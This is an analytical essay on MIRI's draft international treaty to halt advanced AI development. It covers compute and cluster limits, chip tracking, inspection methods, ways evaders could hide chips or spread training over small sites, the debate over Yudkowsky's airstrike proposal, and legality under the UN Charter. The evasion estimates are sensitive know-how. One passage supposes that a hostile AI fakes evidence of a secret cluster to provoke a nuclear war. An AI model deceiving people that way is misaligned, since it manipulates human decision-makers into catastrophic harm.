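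Governments have agreed to numerical limits before, including limits below what they already had. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The naval treaty of 1922 required several powers to scrap dozens of warships in total. Those limits were easier to set than a FLOP limit because tonnage and explosive yield measure military power fairly directly, whereas the same number of FLOP produces a more capable AI as algorithms improve.

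### Why sixteen chips

The agreement requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, to prevent developers from evading the training limits in secret. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents so that the rule also covers other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

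If sixteen H100s achieve 40% of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, together they perform

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 6.4 \times 10^{15}$$

operations per second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. To reach 10²⁴ they need a hundred times as long, about five years.

The cluster limit and the training limit support each other. A developer with the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility could break the reporting rule in under three weeks, but would need five years to complete a banned training run. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take about three days, but the developer would have to either bring the extra chips to a monitored facility or hide them.

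Scher and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumption that the developer uses a less precise number format, in which the chips work about twice as fast, and achieves 50% of the rated speed. The table gives the resulting time for each cluster size and the deadline by which they want authorities to have found every cluster of at least that size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding them |
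|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Two years is still a long time to wait for one model, but the ban on post-training starts at 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in 73 days on these assumptions, or in about six months at the slower speed. Someone could therefore download a powerful model and break the ban on a cluster that no inspector is supposed to visit. Reducing the cluster limit to eight H100s, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as clearly safe in their book, would only double the time. Scher and colleagues allow for such a reduction, but they chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

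### Finding existing chips and tracking new ones

Each government would first require everyone with a covered cluster to report it. Officials would compare the reports with the sales records of chip makers and server companies and question the technicians who build data centers. They could also pay owners to hand over their chips or subsidize their electricity at a monitored site. Owners could keep their property. Large data centers could stay where they are once inspectors installed cameras and other equipment, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared facilities that their owners could use remotely. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, since people could otherwise report chips as broken and repair them later.

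The agreement sets inconsistent deadlines for finding and consolidating covered clusters. Article 5 gives countries 120 days for all of them, but the schedule in an appendix allows two years for the smallest. The longer deadline leaves a serious gap, because a hidden cluster of 50 H100s could complete a banned training run in about eight months.

The START I treaty of 1991 is a precedent for this kind of declaration. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. However, those governments owned the weapons and already knew where they were, whereas private companies own most AI chips, and a government may not know about all the chips in its own country.

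New chips are much easier to track, since very few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs, and three companies make the special memory these chips use. Scher guesses that about three factories make almost all the processors. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. By default, countries outside the agreement could not buy the chips or the machines for making them.

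A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor each other's former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing the vehicles that came out and sometimes X-raying them. Taiwan is a harder diplomatic problem because China does not recognize it as a state. Taiwan is outside the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They also note that China is developing its own chip industry, which would give inspectors more factories to monitor.

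### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a chip must also know what it is being used for, because the same chip can run an old model for customers or train a new one. The MIRI agreement would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in the data centers. Instruments would measure the chips' power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what jobs the chips had run, and inspectors could rerun a small part of a job elsewhere to check whether the results matched.

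Network traffic can help inspectors tell whether a data center is training a large model. Developers usually train large models by giving different groups of chips different data. After each step, the groups exchange the changes they have calculated for the model's weights, which requires very fast connections. Groups of chips that only answer users' questions have little to exchange, so inspectors could let a data center keep its chips but restrict the connections between groups. In principle, the data center could still serve its customers but could not train a large model efficiently.

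The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide and has placed more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. A camera can show whether anyone has moved nuclear fuel, but not what a chip is calculating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also notes that computing power has far more legitimate uses than the material for a bomb.

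The agreement would also cover military and intelligence data centers, but foreign inspectors might get less access to them and have to rely more on instruments. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign without this concession. Inspections could therefore be weakest where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

### Catching a country that cheats

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to look for violations using their own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, rather than take each other's word or rely entirely on international staff. Each country would promise not to interfere with the other's efforts. Washington and Moscow made similar promises in their 1972 treaty on missile defense. The agreement's technical staff would have to give both governments everything they learned.

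If intelligence pointed to a particular building, a country could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but made inspections harder to start. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas the MIRI agreement requires every council member to agree. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on its own soil. MIRI's earlier draft required only a majority of fifteen countries.

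If China vetoed an inspection of a suspicious warehouse, American officials would have more reason to believe that the warehouse held chips. They could then pursue the agreement's other remedies, which range from sanctions to military strikes. But they would be acting on a suspicion that an inspection could have settled peacefully.

The agreement would also protect people who report violations. Countries could not punish them, employers could not hold them to secrecy contracts, and other members would offer them and their families asylum. The main nuclear treaty has no such protection. As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered visas to up to 750 Soviet scientists. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because people working on a secret project might be afraid of superintelligence.

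Large projects would be more likely than small ones to be reported by someone working on them. If each of 100 people on a project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is about 87%. With ten people, it would be 18%. A government that selected and watched its staff carefully could reduce both figures.

### Who would be in charge

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of an Executive Council, which would make all decisions by consensus. The council would appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, set technical standards and collect information day to day. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, and the two governments could invite some of them onto the council.

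Scher and colleagues give both governments this power because the agreement needs both of them to succeed. Their precedent is the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side checked the other directly. This arrangement is simpler than a council of fifteen countries and probably easier to start, but other countries would have to accept rules they could not change.

The two governments would also have a surprising degree of control over ordinary research. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Unless the authorities had arranged an exception, a Chinese inspector could therefore hold up a medical model at an American hospital, and an American inspector could do the same in China or any other member country. Inspectors could not take data away, but they would see the code. Scher and colleagues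 list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

The vetoes make the limits difficult to tighten as well as to weaken. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a much more efficient way to train models, the director-general could lower a threshold immediately. The change would expire after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so a government that was benefiting from the old threshold could wait for the change to expire.

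### Hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements to see which parts would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less computation. Finding hidden chips failed first, because a small cluster doesn't stand out in an ordinary building and inspectors would have a great many buildings to search. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remained feasible, because inspectors can follow each chip individually.

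They drew on a worldwide count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch had identified the buildings that housed the chips for only about 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and used only public information, so governments with access to company records would do much better. Smuggled chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

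Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. The largest sites also need transmission lines that are easy to see from above, though a determined government might still hide one. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, about 130 megawatts. Others have suggested putting data centers under water, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could train a leading model there.

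A simpler method is to hide the chips in a factory or other site that uses much more electricity than they do. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers evaders who choose a host that uses at least five times as much power as the chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s would need a host that uses 65 megawatts, and inspectors could visit every such site in a country. Scher and colleagues suggest such inspections for aluminum smelters. Sixteen H100s would need a host that uses only about 100 kilowatts, as many commercial buildings do.

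Inspectors do not have to find every hidden cluster, because the risk of being caught may deter people from trying. The power-monitoring study assumes that a rational evader compares the possible gain with the possible penalty. If $G$ is the gain from success, $K$ the penalty for getting caught and $d$ the chance of getting caught, cheating is not worthwhile when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+K}$$

If the gain from evading the ban equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the evader to deter evasion. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance is enough. How reliable verification must be therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about AI. A president who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has nothing to gain from building it secretly, but one who expects it to bring permanent military dominance may take the risk even if inspectors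 are very likely to detect the project.

Hidden chips also wear out and become outdated. If inspectors track every new chip, an evader cannot replace the old ones, so the hidden supply shrinks from the day the agreement begins. The first few years would be the most dangerous, and inspectors would also have the least experience then.

### Training spread over many small sites

The calculation behind the sixteen-chip limit assumes that an evader uses one cluster. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asked what would happen if the evader connected several clusters over the internet. Rahman is criticizing an agreement written by colleagues at MIRI.

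Ordinary training requires connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line, but newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, about twenty in most of Rahman's examples. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue. This wastes some computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

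Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much computation would be wasted. With two sites of sixteen H100s each, about 80% of the computation remained useful, and the sites passed 10²⁴ FLOP within two years using hardware that cost $1.6 million. Seven sites with a newer chip matched the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 for $6.3 million. To match GPT-4's training computation, an evader would need 101 sites and $91 million. Those sites would hold about 1,600 chips, less than 2% of even the low estimate of the number smuggled into China.

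The larger distributed runs would produce weaker models than their computation suggests. A small site does not have enough memory for a very large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the run matching GPT-4's computation would produce a model only as good as one trained with 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data center. With 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, an evader could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data center would produce an equally good model. It would also be very hard to staff and supply thousands of sites without anyone noticing. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for the 10²⁴ limit, but a less immediate one for the agreement's purpose if superintelligence takes far more computation than that. The limit itself is too high if superintelligence takes less computation than that or only slightly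 more.

These figures come from a simulation that Rahman based on published experiments and checked against Covenant-72B, a real model trained this way. Rahman thinks the estimates for larger runs mostly understate what an evader could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also predicts that distributed training will become a bigger problem, and warns that within a decade governments might no longer be able to physically detect leading training runs.

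The MIRI agreement would prohibit spreading a training run across several small sites, because it treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster wherever they are. It also restricts research on distributed training. But inspectors would have no reason to visit two small sites in different cities, and even if they found one, they might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger cluster.

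Rahman suggests limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Under the present rule, fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips count as about sixteen H100s, but they hold roughly three times as much memory, which lets an evader train a larger model. A memory limit would remove this advantage. The cheapest evasion uses two sites of ordinary H100s, and a memory limit would stop it only if governments set the limit below what sixteen H100s hold.

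The other countermeasures do not depend on the size of a site. Investigators could trace payments or track chips from their original buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could still work if developers spread their training over small clusters. Both would work better for chips made after the agreement began than for those already in private hands.

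### Verification methods that are not ready

Scher said in 2025 that research on checking how people use chips was at an early stage. Ideally, the chips would report what they were doing or block forbidden work. But a chip's owner might be a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time to tamper with it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chips that could withstand such tampering would take two to five years. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress.

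Other researchers are working on instruments that inspectors could attach from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into an NVIDIA chip during training, inference and unrelated work. Some trials hid training inside a job declared as serving users, as a cheating operator might. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* would record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without requiring the operator and the inspector to trust the same processor. This work is useful, but inspectors would need methods that work on tens of thousands of chips at once, against people trying to fool them.

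Limits on network speed are available sooner, but distributed training makes them less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Post-training needs less communication than the first stage of training, so these limits would be least effective at enforcing the ban on improving existing models.

Some people think simple methods would be enough for now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centers, question them and examine the equipment by hand, which would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. This is plausible for a company's main data centers, where a large run involves many people and most of the chips, but it does not help with undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald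 (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to check where chips are, who is using them and for what. They designed these checks to help the United States enforce its export rules within about a year, but think some could also support an international agreement.

Inspectors would also have to watch what existing models do. The agreement lets companies keep running them because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think any model was clearly capable enough to do much toward creating a superintelligence. This assumption is much weaker now that AI companies use their models for a growing share of their own research. Detecting a large training run is easier than deciding whether millions of conversations and programming tasks include forbidden research. An agreement signed today would probably need stricter rules for running models than the 2025 draft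 contains.

The MIRI agreement has a fallback for all of these problems. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors then only have to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for chips in monitored facilities, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. Governments could therefore begin before better methods were ready, but until then they would have to turn off any data center that inspectors could not check, even one that was only serving customers.

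## The use of military force against data centers outside the agreement

Inspectors can switch off a data center only in a country that lets them in. Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article proposed military force when a country refuses, in two passages that people still argue about. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty included the same demand as an article with conditions. Another 2025 proposal would have rival states sabotage one another's AI projects without a treaty.

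### The two disputed passages

The first passage concerns a country outside the agreement that, according to intelligence, is building a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a broken moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The passage assumes that an agreement already exists and that a government carries out the strike. It does not apply to the data centers that companies were running in 2023, which he wanted governments to close by law. He did not specify how large the cluster would have to be, how good the intelligence would have to be, or what governments should try first.

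In the second passage, Yudkowsky asked diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing an all-out nuclear war, and that allies with nuclear weapons would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. He later explained that the allies would destroy a data center with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate, accepting the risk that the owner would carry out the threat. Because the passage left out who would launch first, a hurried reader could take it as a threat to use nuclear weapons.

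His explanation fits the words "run some risk" better than the alternative, since a country that planned to launch nuclear weapons would be doing more than running a risk. But "some risk" suggests a limit, whereas the order of priorities in the other half of the passage, if applied strictly, would justify even an almost certain nuclear war to remove a tiny chance of extinction by AI. The article gave no figure for how much risk would be too much.

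### What people heard

A reporter raised the article the day after it appeared, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He quoted its warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had a comprehensive process in place and thanked him for the drama. Neither mentioned airstrikes or nuclear war, so the exchange doesn't show how officials regarded the article's demand for military force.

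Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* led with the military demand. The headline is harsh but defensible, because Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war, and he expects advanced AI to cause extinction. The article is less accurate. It reports that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, which he had not written, although it also quotes both passages nearly in full. It then gives a hypothetical example in which the United States and China bomb each other's data centers. In Yudkowsky's scenario, those two countries would ideally be allies within the agreement, and the target would be a country that had refused to join.

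On social media, people shortened the proposal to "bombing data centers" or "nuking data centers". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky calls both phrases fabricated quotations. He says he had only a day to write the TIME article but thought he had worded the sentence containing the proposal carefully. His complaint about the first phrase is partly a quibble, since an airstrike on a data center does bomb it. But the short version omits the treaty, the refusal to join it, and the government carrying out the strike, so it could also describe an attack by an individual.

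One source of the nuclear version is an interview Yudkowsky gave before the TIME article. He was trying to picture a world that had successfully banned dangerous AI, and he spoke of a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* brought this up, and another pointed to Yudkowsky's retraction. He wrote that he had forgotten the remark and had been speaking off the cuff at a time when he thought no such policy was possible. He took it back and apologized. People were therefore right that he had once talked about using nuclear weapons to enforce a ban, but he did so in the interview rather than the TIME article.

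### Objections to the threat

One critic, writing soon after the article appeared, asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping became convinced AI was about to cause extinction and threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably speed up their AI research in case it helped them defend themselves, take less care over safety, and hide their data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start a war. The critic thought that a coalition threatening a nuclear-armed country outside its treaty would face the same choice.

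The comparison leaves out that the coalition's members would already have given up the kind of AI they were forbidding. The other country would not fall behind them by complying, which might make the threat easier to obey. It would still have the same reason to fear a second demand.

The critic also doubted that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would need to risk it. Such a world could spend trillions of dollars on alignment research and put the best people in every field to work on it. It could impose sanctions on a country outside the agreement, cut off its supply of chips and try to cut its internet connections. Yudkowsky can accept most of this and still want airstrikes available if these measures fail. The objection then applies to how early governments would use airstrikes, which the article left open.

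The critic also objected to enforcing the agreement on countries that had not consented to it. In the critic's example, Uganda trains an AI to find a cure for a disease plaguing the country. Foreign governments with which Uganda has signed no agreement order it to stop, and bomb it if it doesn't. The critic considered this wrong even if the foreigners offered compensation. Another opponent, who put the risk from AI at about 1%, complained of "GPU imperialism". Yudkowsky's answer depends on his view that a superintelligence built in Uganda would kill people everywhere, which would give foreigners the same interest in the project as Ugandans. Someone who doubts this will see the policy as powerful countries keeping a useful technology from a poor one.

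A last objection, based on Yudkowsky's own fears, is that a hostile AI that already existed might benefit from a nuclear war if it could survive one. Without building anything in a nuclear-armed country, it could fake evidence of a secret cluster there to provoke an attack, much as bad intelligence about Iraqi weapons helped to start a war in 2003. The more readily governments strike on intelligence alone, the more likely this deception would be to succeed.

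The critic granted that the proposal might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain, and addressed the argument to people who disagree with him about that. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the discussion overblown because he had only described how governments would enforce a treaty. But most treaties do not rely on military force. A country that breaks one usually faces sanctions, or the other parties stop honoring their own commitments. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that an alliance prepared to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary".

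### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, which he calls one of the great triumphs of the period after the Second World War. He sees no reason to break it over a data center, since a conventional missile would destroy the building. His main example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats tell it that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its leaders probably know how that would end for them, but he would accept the risk.

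Limiting which weapons the coalition uses narrows the proposal but doesn't make it safe. A government that sees missiles coming may not know what they carry or whether the data center is the only target. If it keeps missiles or command posts near the data center, it may fear that the attack is meant to disarm it.

He also defends having written about force so plainly. He argues that wars have started because one country failed to understand what would make another fight. He cites Hitler's failure to take British warnings about Poland seriously in 1939 and a similar misunderstanding before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. If several powers had decided they would destroy a large Russian GPU cluster, Russia would need to know this in advance, even if the powers were wrong about the danger. Otherwise it might count on its nuclear weapons to make them back down.

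Yudkowsky blames the misunderstanding of 1939 on soft diplomatic language that Hitler read for himself. A reader corrected him, noting that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing and had the embassy in London send translations from newspapers that favored appeasement. On this account, a clearer message might not have helped, because Hitler doubted that Britain would act on it. A coalition would face the same difficulty with a threat that might lead to nuclear war, since the other country would have good reason to think that no sane government would carry it out. The coalition would need to word its threat clearly and also persuade others that it fears superintelligence enough to act on it.

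His remaining reply concerns the word "violence". He writes that all law rests on force, and he thinks an honest advocate of a law or treaty should admit it. He also says, unnecessarily, that he sees little moral difference between threatening force and using it. But people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its penalties, whereas they cannot predict or avoid a stranger with a grudge. He wants the force behind a halt to be like the law's, so predictable that nobody has to use it.

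The distinction does carry over to some extent, because a country outside the agreement could avoid an airstrike by not building the data center. Consistent enforcement would matter a great deal. If the coalition bombed a site in Uganda but only complained about one in Russia, governments would learn that they could avoid a strike by acquiring nuclear weapons before building a data center.

### The attack of April 2026

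Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that a 20-year-old man traveled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company and threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence on 10 April. He then went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. These allegations come from a criminal complaint and had not yet been proven.

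Two days after that attack, someone fired a gun near Altman's property and police arrested two people. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

The suspect in the first attack seems to have shared the proponents' fear. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction" and had joined an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". The federal account of the case does not mention Yudkowsky or airstrikes. The evidence therefore connects the attack to the belief that AI will cause extinction, but not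 to the proposal that governments should bomb rogue data centers. It cannot show whether years of talk about airstrikes made violence easier for him to imagine.

The proponents condemned the attack. The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, wrote that nearly all the movement's leading voices had opposed violence for years, except what a state needs to enforce its laws. Yudkowsky wrote that Altman, like everybody else, should have nothing to fear except the law. He thinks leaders have some duty to ask their followers to behave, but that the risk of a disturbed person acting should not stop anyone from discussing a danger to everyone. He also accused some supporters of faster AI development of taunting their opponents for not being violent, because violence would discredit them.

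His main argument was that attacks on individuals cannot work, because others would continue the research, just as they would if one laboratory stopped voluntarily. Stopping 5% of AI research, he said, would not save 5% of people but only delay everyone's death slightly. Some readers were uneasy that his argument seemed to rest so much on practicality, and asked whether he would approve of terrorism that worked. He said he would not, and pointed them to an older essay in which he argues that people should not trust themselves to do terrible things for good ends.

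The evidence that violence damages a cause is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. One reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests do not work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. The reader cited a 2021 analysis of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Stories about peaceful protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect, while stories about violent protest had no clear effect in either direction. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on violence not helping, however, so it does not require evidence that violence backfires.

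The same argument applies to his own proposal. Destroying one data center is as futile as removing one executive if every other data center keeps running, no matter who destroys it. An airstrike can prevent a superintelligence only after most of the world has stopped trying to build one, so he proposed airstrikes only as a way to enforce an agreement.

### When a strike would be worth the risk

Let $p$ be the chance that a data center will cause human extinction if nobody attacks it, and $s$ the chance that a strike would prevent this. Let $q$ be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and $L$ the loss from that war as a share of the loss from extinction. If governments leave the site alone, the expected loss is $p$. If they strike, it is about

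$$p(1-s)+qL$$

because the strike may fail and may also start a war. Striking has the lower expected loss when

$$ps>qL \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{qL}{s}$$

With $s = 0.8$, $q = 0.1$ and $L = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.05 divided by 0.8, or about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and the threshold varies widely with the circumstances.

| Case | $s$ | $q$ | $L$ | Threshold for $p$ |
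|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| A target with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| The same as the first, but humanity recovers and future generations count | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| A well-protected site in a major nuclear power | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |

The risk from one particular site, $p$, may be far lower than the risk of extinction from AI in general, which many people who worry about AI put above the first threshold of 6%. Suppose intelligence agencies are 70% sure that a building holds a forbidden project. If it does, the project has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence before anyone can stop it by other means, and a superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone. Then $p$ is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.3%, which barely passes the threshold. If the agencies are only 50% sure, $p$ is 4.5% and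 does not pass. Even someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore oppose many possible strikes on nuclear-armed countries.

The formula also compares a strike with doing nothing, but governments would have other options. If sanctions had a 60% chance of stopping the project and carried no risk of nuclear war, a strike with an 80% chance would add only 20 percentage points. The threshold would rise to 0.05 divided by 0.2, or 25%. This illustrates the critic's point about alternatives and gives governments a strong reason to try sanctions first if they have time.

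If each strike carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, ten strikes would carry a 65% chance of at least one. Each strike might also lead other countries to bury their data centers, put them in cities or build nuclear weapons to protect them, which would reduce $s$ and raise $q$ for the next strike. A credible threat, however, may prevent a forbidden project from starting, giving the coalition the benefit without a strike. The formula omits that benefit too, along with the people a conventional strike would kill.

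A strike on a data center destroys chips but not necessarily the AI. If the owner has copied the model's weights to another site, $s$ may be much lower than the damage to the building suggests. Bombing works best before or during training, when the model is not yet dangerous and the evidence that it will become dangerous is weakest.

Perhaps the worst problem is that the attacker and the target would assign different values to $p$. The target's leaders presumably think their project is safe, or they would not be building it. They would put $p$ close to zero and see the strike as an unprovoked attack on an expensive, harmless building, and they are likely to respond as they would to any other unprovoked attack.

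### What Article XII would allow

The MIRI agreement calls such measures protective actions and sets out the rules for them in Article XII. A member could act when it had "credible evidence" that someone was working, or about to work, toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies and when time was short, members would first try other measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

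The article would also require the attacker to avoid harming civilians and essential services where practical, and forbid it from using the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. At the start of the attack, or as soon as security allowed, the attacker would have to publish a statement naming the targeted facilities and the conditions for stopping. The attack would have to end if the owner surrendered the chips. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each attack afterward.

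Article XII addresses several complaints about the TIME article. It sets a standard of evidence, though a loose one, and an order in which governments should try different measures. It omits Yudkowsky's claim that preventing AI extinction takes priority over preventing nuclear war. Members would not have to attack anyone, since they would promise only to assist or not to impede reasonable enforcement against outsiders. But the article doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it gives no guidance on how to deal with a target that has them, which was the hardest part of the original proposal.

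Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They made the threat explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because written rules make the power to use force harder to abuse. Deterrence has to work even on leaders who think a superintelligence would be good for them and would not be moved by warnings about extinction.

Despite these safeguards, any member could decide for itself that the evidence was credible and the matter urgent, and attack without asking the council. The council could later find the attack unnecessary and call for sanctions or more monitoring. But the United States and China, the two countries most able to carry out a strike, could each veto a finding against themselves, so the review would restrain only other countries.

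Members could be attacked as well as outsiders. Under the agreement, China could bomb a secret American project, and the United States would have agreed in advance not to treat this as provocation. It is hard to imagine either country keeping that promise. Between these two countries, the agreement relies more on its dispute procedure. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because they hoped governments would wait for an answer before attacking.

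Article XII would still apply to countries that left the agreement. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it kept them and worked toward superintelligence, the remaining members would consider it a legitimate target. Scher and colleagues compare this to the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program, and no country bombed it.

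### The UN Charter and the Osirak strike

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state, so both the ultimatum that Yudkowsky would send to North Korea and the strike itself need a legal basis. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force against a threat to peace under Chapter VII, and a state may defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

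Building a data center is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may use force against an imminent attack. They often cite a test from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute between the United States and Britain over a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The test requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer lawyers accept preventive force against a danger that may develop later. Article XII cites the right of self-defense and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require governments to act first.

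The best argument for treating a strike on a data center as self-defense is that a superintelligence might leave no time to respond. If it could kill everyone soon after its makers switched it on, the last chance for self-defense would come before they switched it on. A government that accepts the proponents' account of the danger might find this convincing. But a legal rule has to work for governments that disagree about the facts, and any state could describe a rival's new technology as a future threat it had to destroy at once.

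The agreement could not solve this problem for countries that never joined. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their other agreements. The United States and China could promise not to punish each other for bombing a third country, but that would not make the bombing lawful.

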